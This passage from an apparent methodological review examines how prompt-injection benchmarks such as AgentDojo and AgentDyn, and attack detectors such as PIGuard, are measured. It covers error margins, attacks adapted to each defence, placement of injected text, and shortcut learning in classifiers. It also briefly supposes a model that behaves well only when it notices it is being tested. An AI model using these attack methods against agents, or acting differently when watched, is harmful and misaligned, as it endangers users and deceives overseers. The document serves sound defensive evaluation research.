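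Running every case many times cannot bring the uncertainty below the floor either. Even if all the residual variance were run-to-run noise, unlimited repetition would only reduce ±9.3 to ±9.1. Repetition also has a limited effect on individual problems. In an example of Miller's, with question difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can remove up to two thirds of the variance, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of one third between runs of the same question. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code-writing test, depending on the model. At those values, unlimited repetition would remove between 41% and 5% of the variance.

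Any list that stays short, including a list of judges, sets a floor on the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies tests in which language models act as judges. Some judges favour particular systems, and the paper's variance formula shows that adding judges reduces the resulting error but adding test items does not.

All of this assumes that the score covers goals beyond the 14, as most readers of a security test would assume. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. If the score is meant to describe only the 560 cases, the test already includes all 14 goals of interest, so the goal term disappears and only the noise between runs is left.

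### Whether the assumed shares are plausible

The 30% share for goals has the largest effect on the example. With tasks still at 10%, the margin would be ±6.2 if the share for goals were 10% and ±12.6 if it were 60%.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that their attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases and 47.7% of all cases, so the rate outside Slack must have been about 39%. By a rough calculation, the difference between Slack and everything else accounts for about 16% of the variance in outcomes. One Travel goal, which asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, never succeeded, though GPT-4o often did one of the two. Counting that goal separately raises the share to about 18%, before allowing for any differences among the remaining goals.

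The 16% can't be attributed to goals alone, because Slack also has its own tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that its attacks do well because the attacker controls much of the text that the tools return. Differences between suites also don't widen the margin if every version of the test has the same mix of suites. Qiu found this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

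Within a single suite, the best indication comes from Alizadeh and colleagues' Banking attacks, where one goal succeeded 93% of the time and another never did. In a test with only those two goals, the goal would explain 87% of the variance. These are extreme cases from one model, but given them, 30% seems a reasonable guess, though it could be too low for some agents.

Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's 47.7% a margin of ±3.9 points, which matches the formula for 629 independent cases. Applying the assumed shares within each suite and allowing for Slack's much higher rate widens the margin to roughly ±11 points.

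### When every attack fails

A clean result needs separate treatment. If all attacks fail, every score equals the average, so both the ordinary standard error and Miller's clustered one are exactly zero. A more sensible approach is to ask how high the true rate could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of occurring. For $n$ independent cases,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

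By the rule of three, no successes in 560 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5%. If the 560 cases carry only as much information as 40 independent attempts, the limit is about 7%. If whether an attack works depends only on the goal and not on the task, the test has only 14 independent outcomes and the limit is 19%.

A tester can't tell from these results which of the limits applies, because identical outcomes contain no information about $\rho$. The tester has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as the results of a weaker agent that fails some cases in the same suite, though $\rho$ may differ between agents.

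Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the only two possibilities are that a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-0.005}{1-0.01}\right)^{n}$$

The factor is about 17 with 560 independent prompts, which is fairly strong evidence, but only 1.2 with 40, which is almost none. Kaur also calculates that a tester needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate, and notes that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. But this calculation requires approximately independent trials, so prompts that largely repeat one another would count as fewer trials.

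Kaur also considers a more extreme dependence, in which a model notices that it is being tested and decides to behave well throughout. Every case would then depend on that one decision, and adding prompts would reveal little about how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

### Too few clusters, and the case for more sources

Even a formula that allows for clusters can fail when there are only a few of them. The usual formulas rest on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated results with a known true success rate for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. With independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often in smaller tests. With clustered questions, the clustered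 interval also fell short in small tests. Only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the clusters came close to its stated coverage at every size.

That method had an advantage, since the artificial data came from the model it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with other assumptions about the true rates, and the method's coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard intervals. Their model has only one kind of cluster, so it would have to be extended to handle a crossed test set. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) favour generalized linear mixed models, which can include one effect for each task and another for each goal.

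Qiu used real answers to test the effect of having few clusters. A small maths model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 of these problems, varying only how many templates they came from.

| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score (points) | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the pool's score |
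|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the real spread more than tripled. With ten templates, the interval missed the true value about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a common way to allow for clusters, raised coverage in that row to 85%, still well short of 95%.

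The templates' intraclass correlation was about 0.74. The correlation was far lower in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the project explained about 3% of the variance for a typical system. Taking 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. The correlation between cases that share an AgentDojo goal probably falls between the two, because the request stays the same in every case, as in a template, but the surrounding task changes much more.

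Qiu suggests estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and using it to widen the interval. On the maths problems, a pilot with 15 of the original questions brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The prediction was less reliable for individual systems, because their correlations varied. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so its users could try the same with older agents' results.

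### Comparing two agents

Shared components do less damage when two agents take the same test. If a goal is hard for both, its difficulty cancels when the analyst subtracts one result from the other. Miller recommends calculating the margin directly from these differences. For two models with equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5 between them, this halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

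When two agents are compared, the effect of a shared component cancels only if it is the same for both. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo with the same injected text in either a tool's output or its description. The average attack success rate differed by only six points between the two places, 37.5% against 31.5%. But moving the text from the output to the description raised the rate for Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%, lowered it for GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%, and reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. If a test uses only one of the two places, the error from that choice can't be estimated from the test's own results, because the place never varies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying such fixed choices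 and reporting how the score changes, since averaging over more cases won't remove their effect.

### Whether the average shifts too

Qiu's experiment is also good evidence that reuse alone doesn't push the average score up or down. Cutting the maths problems from 100 templates to ten more than tripled the spread, but the average score stayed within 0.7 points of the pool's. The experiment can't rule out that training inflated the average, because if the model had practised on the original questions, the pool's score would be inflated too.

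On SWE-bench, choosing projects with equal probability lowered the average by three to four points. The average fell because this gave small projects more weight than their share of the 500 tasks, and the systems did worse on them.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, make the stronger claim that "prompt dependence introduces systematic shifts rather than random bias". Their program groups prompts with similar meanings, estimates one success rate for each group, and averages the groups with equal weight. They tried it on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, running each set 25 times on two small language models. They estimate that ordinary methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

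The correction did shift the averages. On one set of prompts, it lowered the attacks' success rate against a model called Mamba from 31% to 26% and raised the rate against one called Pythia from 21% to 24%, shrinking the gap between the models from ten points to two. On another set, it changed Pythia's rate from 70% to 67% with one measure of similarity between prompts and to 73% with another. The corrections did not mostly raise the rates by a clear margin, as they should have if dependence made systems look safer than they are.

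A little algebra explains the shifts. If group $k$ has $n_k$ prompts and a success rate of $p_k$, then

$$\text{average over prompts} - \text{average over groups} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k, p_k)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average group size and the covariance in the numerator measures whether larger groups have higher rates. The two averages differ only if group size and success rate are related. Llewellyn and colleagues themselves observe that the differences are larger when the groups are more unequal in size. The correction thus answers a new question, about the average *kind* of attack instead of the average prompt. That may well be the better question if the designers kept adding variants of whatever worked, but in that case the ordinary average would make the model look *less* robust than it is.

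Their other evidence doesn't show that the ordinary average is biased either. The grouped model cut the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. However, those prompts came from the same groups as the rest of the data, much as a random split of crossed pairs reuses components. Better predictions there mean that groups differ in difficulty, which is already an assumption of the statistical view. Many of the corrected intervals are also narrower than the ordinary ones. For Mamba on the first set, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The method measures uncertainty about these particular groups and leaves out the chance that other designers would have written different ones.

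In a fully crossed suite, every goal appears in the same number of cases, so weighting the goals equally changes nothing. Weighting AgentDojo's four suites equally does change the results, because Workspace is much larger than the others. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o completed the user's task while under attack, averaged equally across the four suites. Repeating the user's request after each tool call raised this average from 60.9% to 69.9%. Weighting the same results by the number of cases in the 949-case version gives a rise from 56.1% to 73.1%, nearly twice as large, because the defence helped most in Workspace.

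## The view that fixed attacks and weak tasks matter more

Wider margins and different weights do not change the text of the attacks. Although Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo by crossing tasks with goals, they called it "unsatisfactory" to measure robustness to prompt injection with a static set of attacks, and gave two reasons. Tests for some other security risks could use attacks that optimise against a particular defence, but the prompt injections available in 2024 were mostly generic. Even where strong attacks exist, a developer can easily build a defence that stops one of them and little else.

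They therefore meant the suite to grow. Researchers can add an attack without changing the tasks, the goals or the functions that check them. They can also score several attacks together, counting a pair as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers give results only for the fixed text supplied with a benchmark, which wraps the same generic message around every attacker's goal.

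On this view, crossing is a sound design, but measured robustness is misleading because the attacks never change, the tests contain errors and the tasks are too easy. No single author makes this whole argument, which combines points from three works. None of them objects to crossing. *AgentDyn* crosses its own 60 user tasks with 28 goals within each suite to make 560 cases. Ma and colleagues keep the existing tasks and goals and change only the injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* proposes repairs to AgentDojo that don't change how tasks and goals are paired.

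### Attacks fitted to each defence

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using the 389 AgentDojo cases in Banking, Slack and Travel. They left out Workspace because agents in preliminary runs completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. An automatic procedure adapted the injected text to each defended agent, and its only feedback was how often its attempts succeeded. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o-mini and omits three defences that let through at least 39% of the fixed attacks. The first three defences in the table remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, and the last four restrict what the agent may do.

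| Defence | User tasks completed without attack | Attack success, fixed text | Attack success, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

PIGuard drops from joint first among these seven defences to sixth against the adapted text. The adapted text is better at getting past the filters but no stronger in general, since it worked slightly less often than the fixed text on the undefended agent. PIGuard still roughly halves the attack success rate, from 52.4% to 28.0%, but a buyer who relied on the fixed-text results would have expected it to stop every attack.

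The adapted figures may understate a real attacker's success in one way and overstate it in another. Ma and colleagues did not let the procedure return an existing attack unchanged, so a real attacker could do at least as well by using whichever text, existing or adapted, worked better for each goal. But the procedure also chose its text by how often it succeeded with the suite's own user tasks, so that text may do less well with other tasks. Developers gain the same kind of advantage when they pick the best of several versions on a test set.

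The paper gives no margins of error because, it argues, a single success shows what an attacker can do and the main gaps are large. One unusual goal cannot explain PIGuard's gap. The 28.0% represents 109 successes, with 81 in Banking, 16 in Slack and 12 in Travel. Each Banking goal appears in 16 cases, so at least six of the nine goals succeeded at least once. But the gap varies a lot between models. With PIGuard and adapted text, the success rate was 10.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

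Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the document. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The rate was 31.1% when the user named the action but left details to the document, and 17.3% when the request specified everything. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, built from four user tasks. The order was the same with no defence, at 79.2%, 60.5% and 32.3%, so it reflects the tasks more than the filter. The same order held in two of AgentDyn's three suites, but not in the third, where undefended GPT-4o-mini was highly vulnerable whatever the user had asked.

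This gives designers another way to make a test too easy. Only four of the 57 user tasks leave the action unspecified, and none of them is in Travel. A company whose staff often tell an agent to "follow the instructions in the email" should expect worse results than AgentDojo's average, even with the same attack text.

Fixed text could also make a model look more resistant than it is if its developers had trained on that text. *AgentDyn* suggests that this has probably happened with many newer models, and attack success rates without a defense are low in Ma and colleagues' tests, at 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.4-mini. If familiarity with the text were the main reason, new text should have raised these rates sharply, but they rose only to 1.8% and 8.7%. Either these models resist prompt injection more generally, or the procedure for revising the text was too weak to show otherwise.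 It made only six revisions for each target, but a modest increase might not change much, since doubling that number raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

### Errors in the tests

Some test results are wrong simply because the tasks are flawed. In several AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the attack may overwrite the items and the amounts due, so the agent will fail the task even if it ignores the attacker. Other tasks have scoring rules that are too strict. In one, the agent must send a colleague a summary of an article, and the scoring rule requires that the colleague has received exactly one new message. A correct summary therefore counts as a failure if the agent also sends the colleague another message.

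*Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that correcting these faults raised the share of user tasks that undefended GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. The error was substantial, but it affected measured usefulness rather than attack success, and it made the agent look worse than it was. Crossing user tasks with attacks doesn't enlarge the error. A faulty Banking task spoils nine cases instead of one, but it is still one of 16 tasks, so its weight in the average stays the same.

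The same work found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, another test of prompt injection. For each step of a task, the benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools from the full set, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The error had made agents look far less robust than they were, so faults in benchmarks can't be a general explanation for inflated scores.

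Weak attacks are a better candidate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* also tests a defence called the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove injected instructions. With GPT-4o, it brought the attack success rate to 0% on all 949 AgentDojo cases. The researchers then tried three stages of increasingly demanding attacks on the Slack suite, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. The stages added 0, 12.5 and 17.5 percentage points to the success rate, bringing it to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a similar defence, the rate rose from 8% after the first stage to 75.5% after all three.

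A cumulative total depends on the number of attempts as well as their quality. The second stage has seven attacks and the third has ten rounds of revision. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, those two stages would add about 13 and 16 points, close to the Sanitizer's actual results. The revised attacks may therefore have been no better per attempt than those in the second stage. The benchmark's standard attack, however, seems weaker than either, because it had no successes in 949 cases, where a 2% chance would have produced about 19. AutoDojo's 28% doesn't have this problem, since it is the success rate of one chosen text for each target rather than a total over all attempts.

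### Short tasks and the cost of a defence

An AgentDojo task takes 3.49 steps on average, and only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after reading something, by *AgentDyn*'s count. The tasks also rarely involve a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a page's request that the user log in before paying. Such tasks are easy for defences that fix the agent's plan in advance and block any departure from it, and for defences that delete every instruction they find in outside text. AgentDyn's tasks average 7.10 steps, all require replanning, and each contains at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow.

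Defences that had seemed practical stopped the agent from completing most of these tasks. With CaMeL, which has a language model write a fixed program from the user's request, GPT-4o completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks in the *Indirect Prompt Injections* comparison, against 83.0% with no defence. In *AgentDyn* it completed none, against 53.3% with no defence. With the defence that chooses its tools before reading any untrusted data, the completion rate fell from 73.1% to 8.3%. Both defences still had low attack success rates, of 0% and 4.2%, but an agent that does almost nothing is hard to exploit and of little use to its user.

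The evidence that easy tasks mislead is strongest for usefulness, which is also what *AgentDyn* was designed to measure. Its evidence about robustness comes mainly from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions. With the same fixed attack text, Meta SecAlign's attack success rate was 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. The AgentDyn suites don't seem to be easier to attack in general, because undefended GPT-4o had a rate of 37.8% on them, compared with 47.7% in AgentDojo's original results. But 9.0% is only about 50 of the 560 cases, and each goal appears in about 20, so three goals that always succeed would be enough to produce it.

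### Whether the wording is one more component

The fixed attack text is itself a component, and the most widely shared one in the suite, so to that extent the argument about fixed attacks is another case of shared structure. AgentDojo in effect crosses tasks and goals with a third list, of attack texts, that has only one entry. As with any short list, this leaves a minimum error that adding tasks and goals can't reduce, and its size can't be estimated from the test's own results. If developers train or tune a defence on that wording, its score becomes too favourable, for the reason Park and Marcotte gave for familiar proteins.

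The two arguments differ on what the score should describe. Averaging over more wordings would better estimate how well a defence works against a typical one, but an attacker doesn't pick a wording at random. Suppose a filter blocks nine wordings completely and lets the tenth through 28% of the time. The average success rate is 2.8%, but an attacker who finds the tenth wording succeeds 28% of the time. The average is therefore the wrong figure for judging security. This problem is separate from shared components, since adding wordings to a crossed test set would only narrow the margin of error around that average.

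Comparing two tests can show how much of a low score depends on the wording and how much on the tasks and goals. The first test uses new tasks and goals with the old wording, and the second uses new wording with the old tasks and goals. A defence that had learned to recognise AgentDojo's particular goals should do worse on the first test, while one that had learned to recognise the standard message should do worse on the second.

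Ma and colleagues didn't set out to make this comparison, but their results allow it because they ran both kinds of text on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Old" tasks and goals are from AgentDojo, "new" ones are from AgentDyn, and "new" wording is the adapted text.

| Defence and model | Old tasks and goals, old wording | Old tasks and goals, new wording | New tasks and goals, old wording | New tasks and goals, new wording |
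|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| None, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 28.0 | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| PIGuard, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| ProtectAI, GPT-4o-mini | 7.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 19.1 |
| ProtectAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| DataFilter, GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 33.4 | 21.4 | 36.6 |
| DataFilter, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.4 | 26.5 | 26.4 | 32.3 |
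| Progent, GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Progent, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 |

For all three filters on GPT-4o-mini, changing the wording raised the rate by much more than changing the tasks and goals. On Gemini, the two changes had about the same effect. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and doesn't inspect the text, was more sensitive to the tasks and goals on both models. This makes sense because a filter has to recognise an attack by its text, whereas Progent has to work out which tools the task requires.

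The results for individual suites strengthen the evidence that PIGuard did not rely on memorised goals. With the old wording, it kept the attack success rate at 0% on both models in two of the three new suites. Those suites have 40 user tasks and 18 goals that do not occur in AgentDojo, so PIGuard can't have relied on knowing AgentDojo's. It also didn't succeed only by disabling the agent, since GPT-4o-mini still completed 30% and 40% of the user tasks in those suites when there was no attack. New wording raised the attack success rates in the same two suites to 11.7% and 13.3%.

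With the old wording, attacks succeeded only in the third suite, DailyLife, in 37 of 200 cases on GPT-4o-mini and 38 on Gemini. New wording added only one success on GPT-4o-mini and three on Gemini. Each goal appears in 20 cases, so as few as two of the ten goals could account for the successes with the old wording. A few goals may therefore have produced the entire apparent effect of new tasks and goals on this filter.

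The comparison does not isolate the effect of novelty, however, because AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, involve more tools and contain legitimate instructions. The new wording also has an advantage over the new tasks, because the procedure fitted it to each defence, while AgentDyn's tasks were not designed to defeat PIGuard in particular. A fairer test would use new tasks and goals of similar difficulty in AgentDojo's existing workplaces. It would also fit the wording on one group of tasks and goals and measure its success on another.

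Any such test would lose its value once developers had trained on it. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) note that information can leak from tests of agents through public task templates and regularities in the simulated environment, among other routes. They recommend held-out environments and private or regularly refreshed suites. For AgentDojo, refreshing only the wording would take little effort and would expose the weakness of a filter like PIGuard, but it would have missed most of Progent's weakness, which appeared only when the tasks and goals changed.

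## Whether attack detectors learn the attack or the dataset

A filter like PIGuard is a classifier trained on attacks and harmless text, often from the same public datasets that researchers later use as tests. If shared material inflates any test scores, it should inflate the scores of these filters. The usual check is leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which researchers train on every source dataset but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until they have left out each dataset once.

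Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this check to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts are ordinary emails, questions and instructions. Fomin's classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the user's message. Each classifier multiplies these numbers by learned weights and uses the sum to determine the score.

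Here the AUC measures how reliably attacks score above harmless prompts.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, each dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are as published, though the AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points.) In ordinary cross-validation, the Llama classifier ranked an attack below a harmless prompt in about one of every 250 comparisons. When datasets were held out of training, it did so in about one of every 11. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but these did not reveal the drop. The classifier's AUC on them was 0.997, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

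### What the source of a prompt gives away

Fomin used 17 datasets after merging two that were built on the same password game. Six contain only attacks, and five, including the Enron email collection, contain only harmless prompts. A classifier can therefore label an Enron email harmless by recognising its source, without checking for an attack.

Based on the published dataset sizes, a program that used only this shortcut, scoring each prompt by its source dataset's share of attacks, would reach an AUC of about 0.97. That is well above the 0.912 that the real classifier reached on unfamiliar datasets. The source is also easy to recognise, since a classifier that Fomin trained on the same Llama activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. The attack classifiers can't have relied on the source alone, because their AUC of 0.996 is higher than any program could reach that way.

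To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, each ideally standing for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after dataset $i$ is removed, the coefficient retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

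A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, meaning it lost more than half its weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was removed. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The Llama share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

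Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, however. Six of the Llama shortcuts trace to Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. Every Mosscap prompt carries the same system message with the same secret word, so a feature could be recognising only that message. But Mosscap is also the main source of password attacks, so a feature that had learned to recognise password theft might lose its weight too. When Fomin deleted all 14 features, the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866 because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

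None of the seven remedies Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. Training the classifier to ignore the source raised held-out accuracy by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Giving small datasets or rare kinds of attack more weight lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing attacks against harmless prompts changed almost nothing. Deleting Gemma's 22 shortcut features added 0.7 points.

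For the seventh remedy, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on INJECAGENT, for an overall loss of 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions had practically no effect. The information that identifies a dataset thus seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

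### A new source or a new kind of attack

Both procedures score the same prompts but use different training data, so the gap can't come from harder test cases. Holding out a dataset is meant to remove its format and style from training, but it can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. A lower score caused by those missing examples would show a limit to what the classifier had learned but wouldn't imply that it had learned to recognize the dataset instead of the attack.

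Fomin's results allow a rough check. If the lack of similar attacks explained most of the drop in performance, holding out a whole category of attack should cause a much larger drop than holding out one dataset.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in outside text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
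| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

It made hardly any difference for jailbreaks and injections. Other datasets in the same category had helped little to begin with, so the broad kind of attack can't explain much of the fall there. The result was different for harmful requests, where training on either of the category's two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, evidently helped the classifier on the other.

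These categories are broad, though. "Injections in outside text" covers instructions hidden in emails, tables, code and tool responses, so a new dataset may contain a new kind of attack within its category. Even among harmful requests, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. The comparison makes the source a more likely explanation than the category, but it can't rule out finer differences between attacks.

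Datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts give a second check, because recognising the dataset doesn't reveal whether a prompt is an attack. On five of these, Fomin still found an average gap of 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2, so the gap isn't confined to datasets with a single label. But mixed datasets also differ from one another, including in how they define an attack, so this result doesn't prove that unfamiliar attacks cause the gap either.

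Part of the fall in AUC may also come from differences in scale between the classifiers' scores. The held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it compares attacks scored by one with harmless prompts scored by another. Fomin found that the best threshold for raising an alarm ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A classifier that ranks its own prompts well can still lower the pooled AUC if its scores are generally lower than the others'. Such a classifier can tell attacks from harmless text, but the difference in scale is a problem for a user who has to choose a threshold in advance.

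The results are also less precise than they would be with 105,000 independent prompts. Fomin calculates a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912 by treating the prompts as independent. Average accuracy with a dataset held out was 80.6%, with a margin of about ±8 points if the 17 datasets are counted as the independent units. In INJECAGENT, for example, the 1,054 crossed cases share a format so distinctive that classifiers detect almost all of them or almost none. The classifiers detected 98.9% of these cases on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

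### The same attack in different surroundings

A more direct test keeps the attack fixed and changes the text around it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) did this with three released detectors. Some instructions hijack a model without harmful wording, such as an order to answer in emoji. ProtectAI's detector gave these instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside an ordinary document. The score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction but 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding, so length did not explain the drop. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors scored these instructions below 0.05 both alone and inside a document.

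Biswas also set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then applied it to other material. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks but between 69% and 97% of hijacking instructions inside documents. They already missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the dataset used to set the threshold, so the change of material can't account for all of these misses. Biswas puts more emphasis on how confident the misses were, with scores that implied at least 99% certainty that the text was harmless. But the thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had to score below 0.028, which implies at least 97% certainty.

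In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors and searched the training data of two of them for copies of the test material. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that PIGuard stopped every fixed AgentDojo attack. The difference is probably due to the threshold. At its default setting, PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the user tasks.

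The audit also tested whether PIGuard is better at detecting attacks that appeared in its training data. That data contained 53 of INJECAGENT's 62 attacker instructions, but as short stand-alone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the tool outputs of a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used the 53 instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. With only nine unseen instructions, the test can't rule out a modest benefit from training on an attack, but a detector that had memorised the attacks should have done much better on the 53 it was trained on.

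In Liu's comparison, a detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on text that looks like an agent's inputs. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks and all of those in the shop, but only 37.7% of BIPIA's. For detectors like these, the form of the input seems to be the shared component that matters most, much more than the attacker's goal. The cases in a crossed test set usually all have the same form, so holding out some of the goals would not remove this advantage.

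### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A detector can still learn the dataset rather than the attack when related items are kept together in the split. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) put every paraphrase or disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split as its original. Their best detector reached an F1 of 0.988 on the test portion. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. But the same detector blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, taken from public collections.

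No threshold fixed this. Among settings with an F1 of at least 0.95, the lowest average false alarm rate on these prompts was about 23%. Shire and Kim then added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. False alarms almost vanished on test prompts written specially for the benchmark, which alone would have suggested that the remedy worked, but the rate stayed far above 10% on prompts from public collections.

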